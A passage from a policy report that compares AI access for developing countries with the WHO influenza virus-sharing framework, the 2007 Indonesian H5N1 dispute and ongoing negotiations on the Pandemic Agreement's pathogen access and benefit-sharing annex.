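The panel recommends spending on data first, because it receives the least investment and many projects can reuse the results. One set of recordings in a local language could serve a clinic's telephone line, a farming service and a test of foreign models. A country with such data can adapt an open language model on rented chips at modest cost. The United Arab Emirates presented a language model for the Emirati dialect at the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). It is a useful example of a local model, though few developing countries have as much money.

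The panel's advice seems right for many public services. A system that recognises crop disease from photographs does not need to write software, and it may be more useful if it runs on a cheap phone without an internet connection. Countries would still need to test the models they adapt, and they would depend on foreign companies to keep releasing good open ones.

Cyber defence is a harder case. The panel says that countries can avoid many AI risks by choosing narrower or adapted models, which is true of risks from their own use. But an attacker with a frontier model can still break into a tax office that uses no AI, and defenders with weaker models may miss flaws that the attacker finds.

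Poorer countries get some protection without having access themselves. When Microsoft uses Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair a flaw in its products, a clinic in Malawi benefits once someone there installs the update. But Microsoft will not check software that the Malawian government wrote for itself. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. For a government without such a team, a frontier cyber model would mostly produce a list of faults that nobody has time to fix. Access matters more to middle-income countries such as Kenya or Brazil, which have specialists who could use it, and the panel's argument is weaker for them.

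A regulator that wants to examine a frontier model cannot use a substitute. To find out whether a foreign model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, for example, it has to query that model. It would need deeper access to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

The economic argument is also unsettled. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) warns that countries which limit adoption of foreign frontier systems risk falling irreversibly behind, while those which adopt them become dependent on the states that control them. Like Abecassis and colleagues, it proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources to build competitive models. The panel could reply that nobody has yet shown large national gains from frontier models. If those gains appear first in software or drug research, India would have much more to lose by waiting than Sierra Leone, which has little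 of either industry.

### Exchange or aid?

In an exchange, each side gives something because the other does, and can withhold it if the other fails to deliver. The UN fund would be aid rather than exchange, as would regional chip pools if outsiders paid for them. Donors might hope for goodwill or safer systems abroad, but recipients would owe them nothing specific in return and could not insist that donors pay. The Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Bridgetown appeal are, for now, requests for others to act.

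The Paris Declaration contains the beginnings of an exchange between governments and developers. Companies promise to disclose risks, and policy makers recognise the need for clearer liability law, partly to give companies legal certainty. Sierra Leone, which has no frontier developers, can read the published test results like anyone else, but this is closer to a gift than an exchange, because the signatories do not make publication conditional on anything it does.

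China's organisation could be either. If members receive chips or models in return for diplomatic support, they ought to know what support is expected of them before they depend on the supply.

Macron's proposal in Bridgetown would be a real exchange. He wants companies to accept the Paris principles as a condition of access to markets, so a developer would give up some freedom and gain customers. Mottley's condition of sale works the same way on a smaller scale. Both depend on how badly the seller wants the buyer's business, so the European Union has a lot of bargaining power and Barbados, on its own, has very little.

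## How did states agree to trade influenza viruses for vaccines?

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous influenza virus to the laboratories and companies abroad that needed them. The samples gave it bargaining power that it lacked as a customer. Vaccine companies did not depend on Indonesian buyers, so Indonesia could hardly have set conditions of sale like those Mottley wants for AI. The dispute ended four years later in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Under the framework, companies that use such viruses promise vaccine, medicine or other help in return. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (Huvos, 2026) calls it the only functioning global system of access and benefit-sharing for public health.

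### Sovereignty over genetic resources

The legal idea behind the bargain comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that almost every country has joined, though the United States has not. Before the treaty, a company could often collect a plant abroad, make a medicine from it and owe the country of origin nothing, which critics called biopiracy. Under the treaty's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*, each government decides who may use the genetic resources in its territory. A user needs the government's "prior informed consent" and has to agree terms with it. Countries in the treaty must also take steps to share research results and commercial gains fairly with the country that provided the material.

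The Nagoya Protocol of October 2010 added that a government requiring consent must have clear rules, decide in writing within a reasonable time and issue a permit (text in Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Nagoya Protocol*, 2025). The benefits it negotiates may be money or something else, such as training. In a health emergency, governments must "pay due regard" to the danger and may consider the need for fast access and affordable treatment, but the Protocol does not suspend the consent requirement.

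A company working with viruses from 20 countries might therefore need 20 permits and 20 sets of terms. But the Protocol does not apply where a specialised agreement consistent with its aims covers a particular resource. The PIP Framework seems to be such an agreement, though it covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Seasonal influenza viruses remain subject to whatever consent laws each country has.

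### Indonesia's refusal

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people and kills many of those it infects. By 16 February 2007 Indonesia had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to WHO figures cited by the American Society of International Law. Foreign scientists wanted Indonesian samples to see whether the virus was changing, whether drugs still worked against it and which strain a vaccine should target.

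Indonesia had sent specimens to two laboratories in WHO's influenza network, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one in Hong Kong, since its first human cases in July 2005. Its complaints began in April 2006. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises an account by the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, and three colleagues. They wrote that foreign scientists had presented findings on Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or telling Indonesia, and that others had offered Indonesian experts co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. WHO had promised in guidance of March 2005 that laboratories would seek permission before publishing or passing samples outside the network.

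In May 2006 eight members of one family in Indonesia fell ill and seven died. Critics accused Indonesia of restricting the genetic data to a small group of researchers, and it responded by having its sequences placed in a public database. But it also began to confirm human cases in its own laboratories, and sent samples abroad only for risk assessment and vaccine development.

Late that year a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to the network. An article circulated by Our World Is Not For Sale, a campaign network, identifies the company as CSL. Indonesia had supplied the virus free and did not expect to be able to afford the vaccine. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that sent them.

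In January 2007 the Indonesian government decided to stop sending samples altogether. WHO had received no virus from Indonesia since the end of 2006, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). Indonesia negotiated with another company, Baxter, to exchange samples for vaccine technology. Poultry World's *Indonesia fights vaccines only rich countries can afford* (2007) reported that Supari wanted a new, legally binding agreement before sharing resumed.

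Indonesia's legal case was stronger than its critics allowed, but for a different reason from the one it gave. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, points out that no treaty then in force obliged a country to send influenza samples to WHO. The network had run for decades on custom and goodwill, with hardly any reference to law. Because Indonesia had accepted no legal duty to share its samples, it was free to keep them.

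Indonesia's appeal to the biodiversity treaty is less convincing. The treaty's definition of genetic material includes microbes, so it arguably covers viruses. But Fidler argues that the treaty protects resources that a country has conserved and wants to keep using, whereas H5N1 had spread to Indonesia from elsewhere and everyone, Indonesians included, wanted to get rid of it. The virus was useful mainly because scientists in many places could study it.

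The United States argued that WHO's revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, required countries to share samples without conditions. Indonesia replied that the regulations require countries to share only "public health information", and that virus samples are not information. Fidler describes a way to reconcile the two positions, in which countries would have to share samples for surveillance unconditionally but could still negotiate over vaccines developed from them. That would have protected surveillance but deprived Indonesia of its only leverage.

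Experts had long recognised that poor countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic, but the problem became urgent for other governments only because Indonesia refused to share its viruses. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine. In May the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, called for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of benefits. Indonesia sent some samples that month "in good faith", an official said in WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*, but complained in August that it still had no fair mechanism.

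Negotiations took another four years. A meeting in November 2007 ended without a deal, though participants acknowledged that trust in the network had broken down. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2010) describes efforts still under way that April to settle the remaining points. The Assembly adopted the Framework on 24 May 2011. Indonesia's tactic had worked, but it weakened surveillance of the virus in the country where it had killed the most people. A pandemic strain emerging there in 2007 might have gone unnoticed abroad for longer.

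### How a virus moves through the system

The network that Indonesia had stopped supplying is now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). Suppose a hospital in Vietnam treats someone infected with a new bird flu. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), Vietnam's national influenza centre should quickly send material from the case to a more advanced laboratory in the network, chosen by Vietnam. By sending it, Vietnam also agrees that the material can be passed on and used under the Framework's standard contracts, so a company does not have to negotiate with the Vietnamese government.

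The advanced laboratory studies the virus and reports back to Vietnam and WHO. It or another laboratory in the network may then make a candidate vaccine virus, a modified version that companies can grow in quantity. The network offers the candidate virus to manufacturers, without favouring any of them, and to laboratories in Vietnam and other member states at the same time. A public online system records each transfer, so Vietnam can see who has received its virus.

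Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1) governs transfers inside the network. Laboratories agree to it when they accept their role in the network, usually without signing a separate document. Several of its clauses address Indonesia's complaints. Laboratories that receive samples must actively involve scientists from the country of origin in research and writing papers, and must acknowledge their contribution. Neither the sending nor the receiving laboratory should seek patents on the materials. A laboratory may pass the materials to an outside company only if the company has signed the second contract, SMTA2. If a laboratory seriously breaks the rules, WHO's director-general can suspend or revoke its place in the network.

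The patent clause does not apply to companies outside the network, and the model SMTA2 contains no equivalent, so a manufacturer may still try to patent a vaccine made with a shared virus. It must provide some benefit in return for the virus.

Only the contracts are legally binding. The Assembly adopted the Framework under an article of WHO's constitution that covers recommendations, and the text uses "should" for the states' duty to send viruses. Under the Framework, Indonesia could again refuse to send them without breaking a treaty obligation. The Framework covers physical material such as specimens, virus and extracted RNA. It encourages laboratories to share sequence data quickly but leaves the terms for using that data to later discussion.

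WHO is supposed to distribute benefits according to public-health risk and need, with priority for developing countries, especially those with cases. A country that sends a virus therefore doesn't earn a particular number of doses, whereas under the biodiversity treaty the provider negotiates its own share. WHO's system suits influenza better, because the country that detects a strain first may not be the one that suffers most from it, and one contract per company is far easier to manage than one per virus. But it gives each country less incentive to share, since a poor country that withheld its samples could still qualify for vaccine on grounds of need.

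### What a manufacturer would owe

SMTA2 is a contract between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives the material. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
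- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or through WHO

The two vaccine percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, must accept one commitment from a similar list. Universities and other recipients need only consider contributing.

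Take a company that will make 100 million doses in a pandemic. The table shows what it would owe WHO under different choices.

| Commitments chosen | Donated (million doses) | Reserved at affordable prices (million doses) | Left to sell freely (million doses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate 10%, reserve 10% | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Donate 5%, reserve 5% | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Donate 20%, reserve 20% | 20 | 20 | 60 |
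| Donate 10%, license technology | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Both kinds of licence | 0 | 0 | 100 |

As an illustration, if the company sold 100 million doses at an ordinary price of $10 each, it would earn $1 billion. If it instead donated 10% of them and reserved another 10% for sale at an affordable price of $4, it would earn $800 million from ordinary customers and $40 million from the reserved doses, or 16% less in total. The model contract does not define "affordable", so WHO and the company have to agree on the price or a way to calculate it.

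The last row shows that a vaccine company could meet its duty under the wording of the model contract without supplying any doses. Most companies do not seem to have done this. According to KEI (2023), an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, the contracts with vaccine manufacturers generally combine donated and reserved doses.

The commitment covers when WHO gets doses as well as how many. If the company makes 10 million doses a month for ten months, the first row entitles WHO to a million free doses and a million cheaper ones every month, from the first month on. The company can't fill all its other orders before supplying WHO. But because the commitment is a percentage of production, WHO gets fewer doses if production goes badly.

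The contract originally applied only to those who received the material directly, so a company could have hired a laboratory to work with the virus and argued that it had received nothing itself. In 2019 the Assembly extended the contract to some indirect users through an amendment described in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*. Enforcement may also be imperfect. Each shipment comes with a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA2, which suggests that the virus sometimes arrives before the parties have finished negotiating.

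### The annual contribution

Between pandemics, companies that use GISRS and make influenza vaccines, drugs or tests also pay WHO a combined sum equal to half the network's running costs. The network cost about $56.5 million to run in 2010, and WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the companies' annual total as $28 million. WHO divides this total among them according to their nature and capacity. It uses the money to prepare countries for pandemics, respond to them and run the Framework's secretariat.

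WHO can collect this payment even in years when no dangerous strain appears, because it does not depend on whether a company receives a particular virus. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep the network working, because they rely on it each year to decide which strains to put in seasonal vaccines.

### Results after 15 years

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA2s and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Companies have also promised up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and, as of December 2025, 250,000 diagnostic kits.

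Almost all the emergency supplies depend on 17 of the 93 contracts listed in an undated breakdown in WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. Fifteen of the 17 are with makers of vaccines and antivirals, and two are with large diagnostics companies. The vaccine and antiviral makers do include five multinationals and the largest manufacturer in the developing world. The other 76 contracts are with academic and research institutions, which are not required to provide anything, although 29 of them offered something, mostly training.

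Sparrow and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world could make about 4.15 billion doses of pandemic influenza vaccine in a year under moderate assumptions. An 11 per cent share for WHO would be roughly 460 million doses, enough for 230 million people if a new strain required two doses each. Billions of people live in countries that don't make the vaccine, so governments would still have to decide whom to vaccinate first, and health workers would probably receive much of the early supply.

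Companies have paid $350 million in annual contributions, about 89% of the $392 million that full payment from 2012 to 2025 would have brought in. WHO's anniversary figures do not include total spending, and part of the money is meant to stay in reserve until a pandemic. The funds have supported 86 countries. Even if those countries had received all $350 million, each would have had an average of less than $300,000 a year. That could train laboratory staff or buy some equipment but could not pay for a national laboratory system, and Huvos describes the funds as limited and supplementary.

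Some countries that received this money say it helped them. Egypt's drug regulator credits the Framework with helping it become the first in Africa to reach WHO's third level of maturity for both vaccines and medicines. Armenia and Bolivia report better influenza surveillance and laboratories. These accounts come from recipients and appear on WHO's own website, so they are weak evidence of the programme's overall effect, though the Egyptian result is specific.

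### The donations of 2009

When a new H1N1 influenza strain appeared in April 2009 and caused a pandemic, governments were still negotiating and had no contracts for sharing vaccine. Wealthy countries had already arranged to buy most of the vaccine that factories could produce. In September the United States promised to donate a tenth of its supply, and several other countries made similar offers. But in October, with production running late, American officials decided to vaccinate Americans at high risk first.

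WHO delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries. The first shipments went out in early 2010, after the autumn wave in the northern hemisphere had peaked. An independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, concluded that most doses arrived long after they would have done the most good.

WHO estimates that it has now secured about four times as much vaccine as was available during the 2009 pandemic. This must mean four times the doses WHO had available to distribute, since 11% of production could not be four times what the whole world made in 2009. Getting vaccine sooner could matter more than getting more of it. A new vaccine would still take months to develop and manufacture, but WHO would have a claim on the first batches and would not have to wait for a government to decide it could spare some.

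### Why companies and countries agreed

The Framework covers only influenza viruses, and companies already knew how to make vaccines against them. A negotiator could therefore write "10% of pandemic vaccine production" into a contract, and both sides would know roughly what it meant. But companies owed nothing under the Framework during the COVID-19 pandemic, because a coronavirus caused it.

States also had a working laboratory network. Countries had been sending influenza viruses through WHO for about 50 years before Indonesia stopped, so the negotiators could add contracts to a system that manufacturers already used. They did not need to invent a way to collect samples or persuade scientists to trust an unfamiliar institution. WHO could track the viruses because they passed through known laboratories and because vaccine companies then usually needed the physical virus.

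Because few companies make influenza vaccine on a large scale, fifteen agreements can cover a meaningful share of world production, and WHO can review them at least every four years, as the contracts require. A company that expects to keep working with the network would also find it awkward to refuse to sign.

Companies had reason to sign before an emergency because they gave up little at the time. They owe the doses only if a pandemic comes, and nobody knows in advance which countries will be desperate or what they would pay. Once a pandemic begins, each reserved dose has an identifiable buyer, often a government with great influence over the manufacturer. WHO would have found it much harder to obtain 10% of production in October 2009 than in a year without a pandemic.

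No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether companies will deliver. The contracts bind the companies but not the governments of the countries where they have factories. In 2009 the Australian government required CSL, whose vaccine plans had angered Indonesia, to meet Australia's needs before exporting to the United States. A government might also put its own country's needs ahead of the doses a company owes WHO, whatever the contract requires. Arbitrators could later find the company in breach or excuse it, but a ruling a year later would come too late to get the vaccine to people when they needed it.

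Some governments have sought additional protection. In May 2026 the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, signed an agreement with CSL Seqirus, CSL's influenza vaccine business. According to PAHO (2026), the agreement reserves a fixed percentage of the company's pandemic vaccine for participating countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. These countries will have an option on an initial allocation, in addition to anything they receive through the PIP Framework. However, the agreement could be just as vulnerable to an export ban.

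## Why is the pandemic treaty's pathogen-sharing system still unfinished?

After COVID-19, which the PIP Framework did not cover, WHO's members negotiated a broader treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. They adopted it on 20 May 2025, a day after approving it by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. But they postponed the hardest part, a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system that would extend the PIP Framework's bargain on influenza to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Eighteen months later, they still disagree about whether a company must promise vaccine before it can get access to a virus or its genetic sequence.

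### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 of the treaty (WHO, 2025) covers physical samples and "sequence information", the genetic code that a laboratory reads from them. Countries should share samples and sequence information quickly and, "on an equal footing", receive a fair share of the benefits.

The main benefit comes in a pandemic emergency, when each "participating manufacturer" must give WHO rapid access to some of its vaccines, treatments and tests under a binding contract. The target is 20% of production as it leaves the factory. The company must donate at least 10% of production and reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A factory making 50 million doses a month would donate at least 5 million and aim to reserve another 5 million. The donation is a firm minimum, but the treaty allows "flexibility" on the reserved doses. These terms are still stricter than the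 influenza contracts, which do not oblige every vaccine company to supply doses.

The treaty leaves large gaps for an annex to fill. No company owes anything until the annex defines "participating manufacturer". Article 12 also sets no percentage for a public health emergency of international concern, which is WHO's level of alarm below a pandemic emergency. Mpox reached that level in 2022 and again in 2024. Many African governments may therefore need help with these smaller emergencies more often than with pandemics.

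Another passage requires the system to address "traceability measures and open access to data". This wording accommodates both the governments that wanted to know who was using their data and those that wanted anyone to be able to use it. The text is also weak on export bans, since it only recognises that emergency trade measures should be targeted and temporary.

### A treaty nobody can sign

Under Article 31, the Agreement opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts the PABS annex. The annex will be legally part of the Agreement, so a government that signed now would be accepting terms that have not yet been written. The rule also protects developing countries' bargaining position. Without it, wealthy countries could have brought the rest of the treaty into force, including its duties on disease prevention, and left the annex unfinished.

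The negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, points out that the same decision requires them to develop binding contracts for signature with WHO, which leaves less room for a system of voluntary promises. The Assembly could have held a special session at the end of 2026 to adopt an early deal, but negotiators thought that unlikely.

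Delegates ended their ninth round of talks in Geneva on 13 November. The Brazilian co-chair spoke of significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), though the public accounts do not specify which disputes the delegates settled. They will meet again in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reaffirmed the new target, the World Health Assembly of May 2027. The treaty then needs sixty ratifications to take effect, so it may well not bind any state before 2028.

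### The African federated model

Two rival designs have dominated the talks since July. African countries united behind a "federated" model, while the EU and allied developed countries backed a "hybrid" one (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, 2026).

Under the federated model, a Ugandan laboratory that sequences an unknown virus stores the sequence in a database that Uganda chooses, preferably a national one. A researcher in Lyon registers once with a central WHO hub, accepts the terms of use and receives a credential that works for every country's database. She sends her analysis to the database, where it runs, and gets back only the results. The hub blocks downloads of the raw sequence unless Uganda permits them. Physical samples are shipped with a permanent identifying code and a contract that every recipient has to sign. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan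 (2026) describe this model in *WHO*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the developing countries' side.

According to *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), a vaccine company would first accept a data agreement with the country or region holding the pathogen's genetic sequence, then sign a contract with WHO. Under that contract, it would set aside 10% of its products to donate and another 10% to sell at cost.

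The case for this design rests largely on COVID-19. Caribbean governments told the July meeting that countries had shared the virus and its sequences promptly, but small island states were still at the end of the queue for vaccines because they had little purchasing power. They said voluntary measures would not help them. African negotiators also want more of the research to happen in Africa. Running the analysis in Kampala, for example, would require servers and trained staff there, so the Africa Group is also asking for money and technical support.

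European negotiators object that such a system could slow access to urgent information. But according to the African proposal, the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, a project spanning 22 countries, works in a similar way and can answer queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That is a good answer to the concern that the technology is slow, but it doesn't account for the time a company and a health ministry might spend arguing over any extra terms the ministry had added.

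The comparison with the European project has another weakness. Users of that project often want a statistic drawn from thousands of human genomes, without seeing anyone's record, whereas a vaccine designer wants the sequence itself. A coronavirus genome is only about 30,000 letters long, short enough to send in an email, and the gene for the surface protein is much shorter. An analysis that shows a company what to put in its vaccine therefore releases the most valuable part of the data. Uganda's protection would come mostly from the contract the company had signed, and much less from the location of the server.

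### The European hybrid model

The hybrid model lets the country that supplies a sample choose its own conditions. The slides presented in July, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), compare the options to traffic lights:

- Green: the recipient signs a shipping agreement covering matters such as laboratory safety, and owes no benefits.
- Orange: the recipient also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later.
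- Red: the recipient gets nothing until it has signed that contract.

Sequences would go into databases that WHO recognises. Users would have to register for some databases, but only click to accept the terms for others. Countries could also keep sharing outside the system under their own access laws.

Supporters of the hybrid model argue that it fits what scientists already do. Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that campaigns for a global public health convention, notes that scientists shared sequences from recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks on several platforms. These included GenBank, which anyone can use without registering, and GISAID, which requires an account. Buder reports that the EU is also concerned that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. Finch supports a hybrid only with added conditions,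 such as enforceable duties to share benefits.

Developing countries reply that a green light breaks the bargain in Article 12. The annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while letting users decide whether to owe anything, according to *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Anonymous databases would also leave WHO having to track down thousands of unidentified users. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan criticise the orange light for having no deadline for signing the contract and no penalty for failing to sign. The EU could easily fix this, since its own 2014 regulation on genetic resources sets a time limit in a similar case.

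The EU answers the complaint about green lights by saying that no country has to choose one, but a red light protects Uganda only while Uganda is the sole source of the virus. Once a traveller carries it to Belgium, a company that dislikes Uganda's terms can ask a Belgian laboratory for the same strain under a green light. Countries that want to attract research would have a reason to offer easy terms, and the strictest provider would gain little by being strict. The federated model would prevent this among members of the treaty if they all used it. It could not stop a country outside the treaty from publishing the sequence, and the United States, which has left WHO, is likely to be outside.

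The two sides are closer on registration than they sound in their speeches. Germany has described GISAID as open access even though users need an account, and Pathoplexus, a newer database, reportedly told negotiators that registration does not necessarily conflict with its values. Both sides' models also include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, permanent identifying codes and binding agreements for samples. A compromise might require all users to register but only commercial users to sign a benefit-sharing contract. Universities already have lighter duties under the influenza framework.

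### Who commits first

Negotiators now disagree about the duty to share pathogens as well as about contracts. Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) that almost every regional bloc called for binding contracts when the eighth round opened in September. The delegates then discussed what a country should do when it finds a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, describes broad agreement on the steps: assess the risk, notify WHO, make the material and sequence available through authorised bodies, and attach a code to each. The delegates could not agree on whether a country would be legally obliged to take these steps.

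Many developed countries want to be notified within 24 hours of such a pathogen being identified. Other countries say a virus found in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet, and want to assess the risk before they notify anyone. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that his side could not accept a duty to share while developed countries rejected access contracts and benefits early in an outbreak. Some developed countries had apparently asked for pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without committing any products for such an emergency.

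Both sides have some reason for caution. A country that shares a virus cannot take it back, and the vaccine it hopes to get in return will not exist for months. A company that signs early is promising part of its output before anyone knows how large or costly the crisis will be. In November, Algeria, speaking for African states, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn providers' trust (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

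### Delinking the vaccine from the virus

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which analysed the influenza contracts, would avoid much of this argument by delinking, which means separating the duty to provide vaccine from who received a sample. Under the annex text in KEI's *IGWG 7* (2026), every member government would require a company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to prove that it has a binding agreement with WHO that meets the terms of Article 12, including the 20% target. The agreement would bind the company whether or not it had used PABS material or data, but only for products used against the pathogen in question.

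KEI's first reason is that it wants scientists to share pathogen data widely and combine it with other data, which is harder if every database operator has to enforce vaccine contracts. Its second is that it expects companies will often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere and then have little incentive to sign any contract. The table applies the different rules to three imaginary vaccine companies.

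| Company | Federated model | Hybrid, green light | Hybrid, red light | KEI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the virus through the WHO system and sells in member countries | Owes doses | Owes only if it volunteers | Owes doses | Owes doses |
| Gets the sequence from a non-member and sells in member countries | Owes nothing | Owes only if it volunteers | Owes nothing | Owes doses |
| Gets the virus through the WHO system and sells only in non-member countries | Owes doses | Owes only if it volunteers | Owes doses | Owes nothing |

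KEI's concern is the second company, and COVID-19 suggests that such companies would be common. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within about two days of the virus's sequence becoming public in January 2020, without needing a sample. The third company is a smaller problem, since few large manufacturers would give up sales in Europe, Japan and most of the rest of the world. An annex could also use both rules, so that a company owed doses if it either took material from the system or sold in a member country.

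Some legal scholars support delinking pathogen access from benefit-sharing on moral grounds. They argue that access and benefit-sharing makes poor countries trade their pathogens for medicine, even though people need a vaccine just as much when the virus came from another country. They add that access contracts for plants and other genetic resources have raised far less money in three decades than governments expected. Their moral objection applies most strongly to deals between one country and one company, and less to Article 12, which, like the PIP Framework, distributes products by risk and need.

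### Would providers lose their leverage?

Many developing countries fear that delinking would take away the leverage that Indonesia gained by withholding viruses. Under KEI's rule, they would share pathogens first and then depend on regulators in Europe and Japan to reject companies without a WHO agreement.

A regulator would probably not carry out this threat during a pandemic, when the company may have the only vaccine that works. Governments could make the threat more believable by requiring companies to sign between pandemics, as a condition of selling their ordinary vaccines. But KEI's text applies only to products for the specific pathogen, so for a new disease the rule would start to matter just when regulators least wanted to enforce it.

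Providers would also be giving up less leverage than Indonesia had in 2007. Providers' leverage lasts until the virus crosses a border or somebody publishes the sequence, which may take only days. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, disputed the idea that companies can manage without the system, arguing that "availability somewhere" is different from timely, lawful and traceable access. A company may pay something for speed and legal certainty. But a provider has the most bargaining power in the first days of an outbreak, when withholding the virus does the most harm, including to its own people.

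Developing countries can also use their votes on the annex as leverage. They could refuse any duty to share viruses unless it came with a market rule like KEI's, and once they had that rule, share every virus without further conditions. Governments would settle the terms once, so researchers would not have to renegotiate them for each sample.

Countries that provide pathogens would still need some protection if wealthy members later stopped enforcing the market rule, and the treaty offers little. A dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree, the planned compliance body can make only non-binding recommendations, and a member cannot leave until at least three years after the treaty takes effect for it. In practice, a provider that felt cheated could respond only by breaking its own promise to share. The annex could let providers suspend sharing with members that fail to enforce the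 market rule, but this would restore part of the link that KEI wants to remove.

### Evidence of delay

Conditions on access have sometimes delayed the sharing of samples, although there are no good figures on how often this happens or how much harm it does. During the Zika epidemic of 2016, the Associated Press reported that Brazil was sharing very few samples. Brazilian law made it difficult for researchers to send genetic material abroad, and a new law still lacked detailed regulations. Some foreign laboratories had to work with strains from earlier outbreaks elsewhere.

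Seasonal influenza viruses have also arrived late at WHO's laboratories while officials worked out whether national laws under the Nagoya Protocol applied to them. Even a short delay matters because experts choose the vaccine strains twice a year on a fixed timetable. Vaccine manufacturers have publicised many of these cases and would benefit from unconditional access, so their account may overstate the problem.

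Removing access laws would not prevent every delay. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, a dangerous bird flu, from the United States for more than a year. The PIP Framework already provided standard terms for sharing such viruses, so uncertainty about terms is very unlikely to have caused the delay.

The Brazilian and seasonal influenza cases are better evidence against unclear laws and separate permits than against conditions on sharing themselves. A company that had already signed a standard WHO contract would have nothing to negotiate when a new virus appeared. Under the Pandemic Agreement, members are to review their national laws so that conflicting rules do not apply once the system starts. But each government aligns its laws only "as it deems appropriate", so slow permit processes might remain.

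### The Omicron travel bans

South Africa's experience in November 2021 shows that sharing quickly can also harm the country that shares. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and published its sequences without asking for anything in return. South Africa announced the discovery on 25 November. Britain restricted travel from six southern African countries within hours, and many other governments soon followed. The American ban covered eight countries and lasted until the end of December.

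The bans began at the start of the summer tourist season. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for its skill at detecting variants, and scientists there warned that cancelled flights could leave their laboratories short of imported chemicals. The bans came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced it. The restrictions may have given some countries a little time to prepare, but they applied to the countries that had reported the variant and not to others that already had it.

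None of the proposals in Geneva would have spared South Africa this loss. A guaranteed share of vaccine does not compensate hotel owners for lost December bookings, and the treaty expressly gives WHO no power to make a country accept travellers. A government deciding whether to report the next variant will probably be more concerned about travel bans than about the PABS contracts. Automatic payments to countries that report early and then face travel bans would address that concern more directly, but neither the African nor the European model includes them.

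## What happened when countries tried to charge for genetic sequence data?

Any company could copy the Omicron sequences and start designing a vaccine without owing South Africa anything. Biodiversity negotiators call genetic sequence data from any organism "digital sequence information" (DSI). Since 2016, governments have discussed how to make companies pay for it, and in 2024 they agreed on a fund to collect the money. By November 2026, the fund had received $10,588.

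### Why control of samples stopped working

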